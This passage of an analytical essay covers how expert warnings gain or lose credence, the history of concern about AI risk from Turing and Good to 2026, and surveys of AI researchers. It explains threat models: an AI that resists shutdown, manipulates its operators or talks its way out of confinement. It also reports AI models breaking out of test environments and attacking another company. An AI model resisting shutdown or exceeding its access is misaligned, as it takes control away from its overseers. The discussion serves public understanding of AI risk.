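Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 local newspapers reported residents' fears, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, began a campaign that reached national television. The state agreed to move 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of about 700 more. Anyone who questioned the early health studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A panel set up by the state's governor endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but its findings had hardly any effect on events.

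Kuran and Sunstein concluded in 1999 that it "remains unproven" that the site had ever been a significant danger to anyone. That doesn't show the site was safe, and Hansen's team would probably have wanted stronger evidence of safety before calling the case a false alarm. The campaign also helped to pass the law that pays for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to real problems that people had ignored.

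A cascade can also work against a true warning. Repeating that a danger is small makes it seem smaller, and people who think otherwise start to doubt themselves. Kuran and Sunstein mention this only briefly, but it fits how British ministers kept repeating Southwood's word "remote".

A simple calculation shows why the size of the crowd is such weak evidence about a warning. Suppose people start with no view about the warning, each gets one private clue that is right 70% of the time, and they announce their opinions in turn. If the first two both say "dangerous", a third person whose own clue points to safety will sensibly side with them, and so will everyone after her. The first two clues will both point to danger 49% of the time if the danger is real and 9% of the time if it is not. The crowd's agreement therefore favours the warning by about 5.4 to 1, whether the crowd numbers three or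 three million, because only the first two people added any evidence.

Similar warnings can get very different amounts of publicity. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the resignation posts of two researchers who accused their AI companies of neglecting safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks one reason is that the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more or less credible than Leike.

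### How far to trust the comparison

With only six cases, it is easy to find patterns. A feature that had nothing to do with the outcome, and was present or absent in each case at random, would still line up perfectly with the four reversals and two upheld dismissals, in one direction or the other, one time in 32. Someone who tried twenty such features would have a 47% chance of at least one perfect match. The people who picked these six features already knew how the cases had ended, and many of the entries in the table are matters of judgement that hindsight could easily bias.

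The reversals also differ in what the experts got wrong. In Cumbria they were wrong about how long the contamination would last, but they were not shown to be wrong about the danger of eating the lamb. Nisbet reports that inspectors tested more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none above the limit. When the Food Standards Agency reassessed the risk in 2010 and 2011, it put the dose to the most exposed people at no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level.

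The comparison also seems to conflict with Mazur, who found that warnings from citizen campaigners and officials were much less likely to be true than those from ordinary research. Here a mother and a group of hill farmers were largely right. The choice of cases to study explains part of this apparent conflict. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* notes that disputes in which local knowledge did better than expert accounts have become "favored sites" for research. Sociologists are unlikely to study farmers who were wrong about their soil.

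Scientists also backed most of the warnings that came true. Anand's hormone measurements at Oxford were ordinary research, as was much of the work on aerosols, so Mazur might well have counted both as research. Citizens did best when they reported something they could observe directly, such as what was in a medical record or how sheep behave in a pen. They did worse when they also tried to explain its cause, as with the cooling towers at Sellafield or the MMR vaccine. Mazur's 31 cases were warnings that a technology damaged people's health, which is nearly always a claim about causes.

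Mazur's clue would also have failed on MMR. That warning came from an academic at a London teaching hospital and appeared in one of the world's leading medical journals, so a reader who went by the source alone would have taken it seriously. The study's small size and lack of a comparison group were better guides, and readers could see both in the paper when it was published.

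## How concern about AI risk moved from the fringe to the mainstream

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Founders of computing voiced this worry half a century before amateurs on internet forums raised the alarm around 2000. The usual account begins with those amateurs, and says that AI researchers laughed at them and then changed their minds after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It is roughly right that researchers dismissed the amateurs, but some of the experts who doubted the risk in the 2000s also asked for more research.

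### Turing, Good and the early speculation

Concern about AI risk is older than computers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of early ideas in 1863 with Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler thought machines would one day rule people, and he wanted every machine destroyed. Muehlhauser ran a small institute that worked on AI risk, so he had a motive to look for distinguished predecessors, but the passages he quotes express the concern clearly enough.

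Alan Turing, who had laid much of the foundation of computer science, took up the idea in 1951. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk that May, he called the danger remote but not astronomically remote. Scholars disagree about how serious he was. Some read these remarks as jokes, others as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

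Even Turing's standing to address the question was disputed. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, a prominent opponent, thought that the relation of mind and brain was a matter for doctors and that mathematicians and physicists were intruding.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, set out the central argument in 1965. At the time he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outperformed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they could. Those machines would in turn design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else after the first such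 machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In 1970 Good considered the obvious remedy of switching the machine off. He pointed out that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, pick older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the problem and hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

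The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but thought people had little choice but to build them, because a more capable civilisation could better survive plagues and asteroids. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that locking such a machine up would fail. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

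None of these people had measurements or a working model of the machines they feared. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. The inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomed the prospect and expected it in 2045. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees put him and Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden et al. think Rees's scepticism was perfectly reasonable at the time. Rees later helped to found a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, including AI.

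### Institutes, forums and philosophers, 2000–2014

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American of 20 with no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first aimed to build a superintelligent machine that was "Friendly", meaning it would act for the good of humanity. The institute later shifted its focus to the dangers of anyone building such a machine, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when. Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991, and later on the forum LessWrong.

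Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who developed some of the ideas from that mailing list, had more standing. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips eventually turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory.

The paperclip example rests on two claims. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still pursue a worthless goal. And certain things help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had listed several of these. A paperclip machine would resist its operators because fewer paperclips would exist if they stopped it. Limiting the goal may not help. A machine told to make a million paperclips and then stop could never be certain of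 its count, and might use up the planet on recounting.

Nate Soares and colleagues expressed Good's worry about the off switch mathematically. A machine that acts to get the highest average score will resist being switched off if that scores lower than carrying on, and will try to get itself switched off if that scores higher.

Giving shutdown the same score as the machine's best plan also fails. Suppose a cautious plan scores 60, while a gamble has equal chances of scoring 100 or 0, an average of 50. The machine should choose the cautious plan. But if being switched off also scores 60, the machine can take the gamble and, if it loses, misbehave until someone presses the off button. It then gets 100 or 60, an average of 80, so it prefers the gamble.

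These arguments assume that an advanced AI would choose its actions by calculating expected scores. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way, and that it is unclear whether an advanced AI would have to. Many of the objections to Bostrom's work are about this assumption.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide audience, helped by praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Neither was an AI researcher, but the warning also gained a leading advocate inside the field. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, began raising the same concern at a conference in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, arguing that in the long run the question was whether anyone could control AI at all. Some machine-learning researchers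 still discounted him as a representative of an older style of AI that their own methods were replacing.

### How AI researchers replied

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society, convened a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term future of the field. The panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. But it wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so it did not strictly dismiss the concerns.

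In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A 2016 report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which looked ahead to life in 2030, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

Ng and the Stanford panel thought dangerous machines were far off, but that does not mean such machines would be safe when they came. Work on preventing a distant danger can be delayed safely only if it can still be finished before the danger arrives, and nobody knew how long that work would take.

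### Safety becomes a research subject

In 2016, researchers including Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Paul Christiano published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set extreme scenarios aside and wrote about accidents that ordinary machine-learning systems could cause. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might learn to shut its eyes instead of cleaning. The paper gave AI researchers problems they could run experiments on, and a major machine-learning conference held a workshop on AI safety the same year.

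One researcher who worked on AI risk in those years has said that open mockery became less common around 2016 and was replaced by indifference. People at conferences would ask what the researcher worked on, hear that it was stopping AI from killing everyone, say that was cool, and then talk about their own projects. Some professors told students that alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values, was a waste of time.

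By this account, attitudes changed from about 2020 because of language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Models such as GPT-3 could do far more than they would reliably do when asked, so alignment had commercial value. Most of the newcomers accepted that alignment was a real technical problem but not that failing to solve it could lead to extinction. In 2021 and 2022 more established researchers began to raise the subject of extinction, often cautiously. This account comes from someone who was already convinced and may remember the doubters' case as weaker than it was.

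Burden et al. report that the computing power used to train the leading AI systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until about 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. Five years of growth at the fastest of these rates would increase computing power about 1,500-fold, compared with about sixfold at the original rate. Opinions of how useful the systems were changed more slowly. Burden et al., who took the danger of future AI seriously, still described the language models of their day as "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks".

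### Hinton and the statement of 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. His research on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He had believed general AI was decades away but now thought it would come sooner. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. LeCun did not sign and continued to argue that the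 fear was misplaced. Leading AI researchers were now divided, and some of the most eminent supported the warning.

Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that the world was in peril.

### The July 2026 statement

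In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. That could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, which is essentially the argument Good made in 1965. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow down, but the signatories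 did not call for a pause.

The first names on the list include Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Olah and Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei, also signed. In personal comments beneath the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and the public interest without mentioning extinction. The companies employ many thousands of people, and the list does not show what those who did not sign think.

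### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030, and that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. He was not a senior figure. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent a total of three years in research at the two companies, only four months of it at Anthropic.

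Replies from Coxon's colleagues carried more weight because they still worked at Anthropic and were responsible for safety there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

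These posts are good evidence of what people inside the company believed, but weaker evidence that the belief is correct, because Coxon and his colleagues published no new measurements with them. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) describes such warnings as impossible to validate, but adds that insiders have seen models the public has not. Two days after the resignation, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

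That Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him.

### How politicians reacted

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and independent senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders and Democratic congressman Greg Casar introduced one later that month. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, demanded urgent action.

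Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was already promoting a bill with Republican support that would require every AI system to have a "kill switch." Good had thought this remedy inadequate in 1970. A switch would help with a system that malfunctions, but not with one clever enough to influence the people who control the switch.

Congressional leaders did much less. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leadership gave no sign of planning a broad law on AI. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly because other offices would then not have to learn the subject.

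On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped AI risk with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

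Trump's rejection differs from the dismissals in the Cumbrian and BSE cases because a president is not a recognised expert on AI. Ministers in those cases were passing on a version of scientific advice, but the best-known scientific advice available to Trump in 2026 tended to support the warning.

### Polls of the public

Many American voters were already unhappy with the industry when Coxon resigned, though often for other reasons. Lichtenberg reports that polls on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, showed opinion evenly split three ways until February and March 2026, when a majority opposed them for the first time.

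In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed a data centre nearby, more than oppose a nuclear plant. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building.

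Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of concern about extinction. Someone with a rising electricity bill may want the industry to slow down without having any view about superintelligence. But this opposition probably made politicians more willing to listen to Coxon, since many of their voters already wanted something done about AI.

### Does the warning serve the industry?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and a technology that could end the world sounds valuable to investors. Critics also say that the companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some Republicans in Congress scoffed at the warnings as a money grab.

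David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated campaign linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run.

Concern about AI risk began outside the AI industry. Good published his argument 45 years before DeepMind was founded, and the Singularity Institute is 15 years older than OpenAI. This concern has often influenced the industry, as people who feared AI joined or started AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more careful one. Their concern may be sincere, but fear of AI has also been part of Anthropic's public image since the beginning.

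Coxon answered the charge by pointing to what he had given up. He left two months before his shares in the company would have become his, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This makes it much harder to believe that he was advertising, but it doesn't show that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The argument doesn't apply to Amodei or Altman, who kept their positions.

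Trump unintentionally offered another reason to doubt the charge that AI companies want regulation to make money. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. If regulation would have that effect, the companies would not be asking for it to make money. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of slower building, which gives his claim some support. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rules that hurt chip makers could still help the largest AI companies against smaller ones.

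People who play down the risk have interests too. Jensen Huang, who calls it overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Basu describes Trump as treating the AI boom as his own achievement. Both sides have money and prestige at stake, so a speaker's interests do little to settle which side is right.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a different criticism in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He accepts that the Anthropic researchers mean what they say, but thinks they are in the grip of an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and then carries it out. He thinks most agents are harmless, and that the dangerous ones are those that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safety checks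 and leave running for days without supervision.

Newport doubts that such agents could become superintelligent, because language models are good at some tasks and poor at others. He also thinks the companies would lose almost nothing by no longer developing the dangerous kind. That is hard to reconcile with the July statement, since the companies are racing to automate AI research, which would also require agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Newport still thinks these agents could do great harm without being superintelligent. He wants the companies to stop building them and suggests that Congress should step in, so his position is closer to Coxon's than to Trump's.

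## What surveys of AI researchers show

People who resign from AI companies or sign open letters choose to speak up, so they may not be typical of their field. Surveys can also reach researchers who never sign anything. Both sides in the argument over AI risk quote these surveys. One side cites the finding that about half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while the other cites the finding that only about 3% name extinction as their greatest worry about AI. Both figures are accurate, but the first measures how likely researchers think such an outcome is, and the second measures how many worry about extinction more than any other risk from AI.

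In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI, the professional society whose 2009 panel had doubted an intelligence explosion, when they expected a superintelligent machine. Most thought it was a long way off, and Etzioni used this to argue that experts were not worried. But his question, like Andrew Ng's remark about Mars, concerned only timing, so the answers did not show whether the fellows were worried.

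In the same year, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers how good or bad the outcome would be. The median answer gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, at a time when leading figures in the field were calling the concern absurd or premature.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 each, and about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal in 2025.

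All respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What the 2023 survey asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
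| The long-run effect being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |

About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

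The survey also asked how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This suggests that in 2023 the field was still inclined to dismiss people warning about AI, even though its own estimates of the risk were far from zero. These views are consistent, since a researcher can believe both that the public fears AI for the wrong reasons and that the danger is real.

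### How much the wording matters

The last question in the table describes a narrower event than the second, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. Its probability should therefore be no higher, yet the median was twice as high. This is partly because people answer in round numbers. On the second question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median fell on the next popular number down, 5%. On the last question, 51% did, so the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points between two random groups of these sizes would arise by chance about one time in ten.

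The answers about timing are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two events are almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The answers also depended on how the survey asked for the date. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put the first event 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for fixed years put it 34 years away.

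The largest known effect of wording on extinction estimates comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A reduction that large would turn an answer of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

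Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents meant a chance as small as one in a million, because someone who believed that and wanted to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5% (Grace 2025, *FAQ*). She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who have not.

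Grace's argument shows that most respondents did not think the risk was negligible, but it gives much less reason to trust their estimates. A person who has never worked out a probability may choose 5% because it sounds small but not dismissive. She agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and should prompt closer study rather than serve as exact figures.

It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. The three questions about extinction include permanent disempowerment, which could mean people survive but no longer decide anything important. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and Grace says shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

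### Who answered

Some critics object to the surveys' whole approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

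If many researchers declined for the same reason, the results would make the field look more worried than it is. Of those invited, 15% took part, and 58% of the participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so only about 9% of everyone invited reported that view. For it to be the majority opinion across all 20,000, nearly half of those who didn't respond would have to share it.

Grace has several reasons to think the respondents are representative. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people did not know that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when they came to the alarming questions. Dietterich was one of a small group who opened the survey and left without answering.

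AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. Campaigners therefore cannot account for the result. But the matching figures are also what one would expect if 5% were a default answer.

### The University College London survey

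*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, including scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. It received 4,260 usable replies, which is 4.3% of the people invited. The paper gives a higher response rate, 7.6%, because it counts everyone who started the survey.

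The survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. Researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk was the main worry for 3.4%, or roughly 126 people, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype about AI.

The size of each category depends on how the team grouped the answers. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% the loss of human agency. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The share may be lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly a quarter of the answers, so this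 group still ranks higher when both sets of categories are merged.

Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, accepts that her judgement shaped the categories. She writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread beyond the small circle where it began, but that such fears are still a small part of researchers' worries.

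The team also found that about 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks overall, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

The London survey asked for the worry that comes to mind first, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of one particular disaster. If every researcher in the world put extinction at 5% and misinformation at 90%, the London survey could have found nobody who named extinction. Similarly, a homeowner might name damp as their biggest worry, put the chance of the house burning down at 1%, and still be sensible to buy insurance.

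The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that most of the gap comes from the question asked. In 2023, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern each of eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. About 86% said that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the harms by how many people felt extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans came tenth. When asked to compare dangers, these respondents gave much the same answer as the Londoners, although they are supposed to be preoccupied with extinction.

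O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The first objection is fair, because nobody has had repeated practice, with feedback, at predicting the effects of superintelligent machines, so AI researchers do not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The second is weaker, because Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers as well as the median, and the spread is very wide.

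An open question is biased too, towards dangers that are already in the news or part of the respondent's daily work, and it takes no account of how bad each one would be. The London survey is the better guide to what researchers think about in an ordinary week. The AI Impacts questions are better for finding out whether researchers dismiss the warning, because a person can put extinction far down a list of worries and still think it needs more study. The AI Impacts results are fairly clear on that point. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

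### Other groups, other numbers

Who is asked affects the results as much as how the question is worded. In Karger's 2022 study, several groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In a February 2026 poll, 59 people invited to a summit that year on threats to humanity's survival gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The organisers had chosen many of them because they already worked on the problem, so the figure can't be taken as the view of the wider field.

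The superforecasters have the best forecasting record of the three groups, but they earned it on questions that resolve within months or a few years. No one knows whether their skill carries over to a question about 2100. AI experts know more about the technology but have a stake in it, and the people who expect it to matter most were probably the most likely to join the field.

Results also differ when questions don't ask for a probability. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of 6,323 people replied, about 5%. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how likely something must be to count as "plausible", so two people who both put the chance at 2% could answer differently.

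### Knowing the arguments

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual term for why Bostrom's paperclip machine would resist being switched off. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such concepts.

The doubters' weaker grasp of the warning's vocabulary may be evidence that they have not examined it, which would count against their dismissal. But the same pattern would appear if the warning were wrong, because people who find an idea unconvincing at first seldom go on to learn its vocabulary, while those drawn to it do. The survey measured doubt and familiarity at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. It would help to give doubters the strongest version of the argument, with the best replies to it, and ask them again.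 With only 111 participants, small differences between groups are also weak evidence.

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind an opinion. In another project, researchers interviewed 25 specialists from leading AI companies and universities about AI that automates AI research. The participants disagreed about whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Academics were eligible only if they had published on self-improving AI, so the interviews can show where informed people differ but not how common each view is among researchers.

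In the AI Impacts surveys, a larger group of researchers considered a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents were more cautious on more concrete questions. For example, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them.

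### Change since 2016

AI Impacts has kept most of its questions the same, which makes its series the best available record of how opinion moved.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting AI safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

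Support for safety research rose by 19 points before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a few months after the second survey closed, and by only two points afterwards. The median estimate of disaster did not move, and the share of researchers giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023. These figures fit badly with the popular story that researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT. The expected date did change after the release, coming 13 years closer in a little over one year, after moving by one year in the previous six.

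A separate 2019 survey, which 524 researchers answered, found a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. The dip from 5% could be real, but people's use of round numbers and a different sample could also produce a gap of that size.

The series also cannot show whether anybody changed their mind. The field grew quickly and each survey went to people who had published in the year before, so the rise in support for safety research could come from older researchers who were persuaded or from younger ones who arrived with different views. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences and the 2023 survey on six sources, though respondents from the added sources gave similar answers. Some questions also went to small groups, including the one on safety research, which only 167 people were asked in 2016, but the 19-point rise in support is still too large to be chance.

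### Since 2024

All the large surveys are out of date. The most recent one with published results, from London, closed in July 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unaided and before AI companies reported that their models had broken into real systems. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

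The most regular recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May in which the panel revisited a question it had first answered in 2025. Asking the same panel again avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts series, which drew a new sample each time.

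The next round, in May and June, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes questions on disasters directly caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model. For many of these, forecasters estimated how likely the harm would be if AI progressed at a particular speed.

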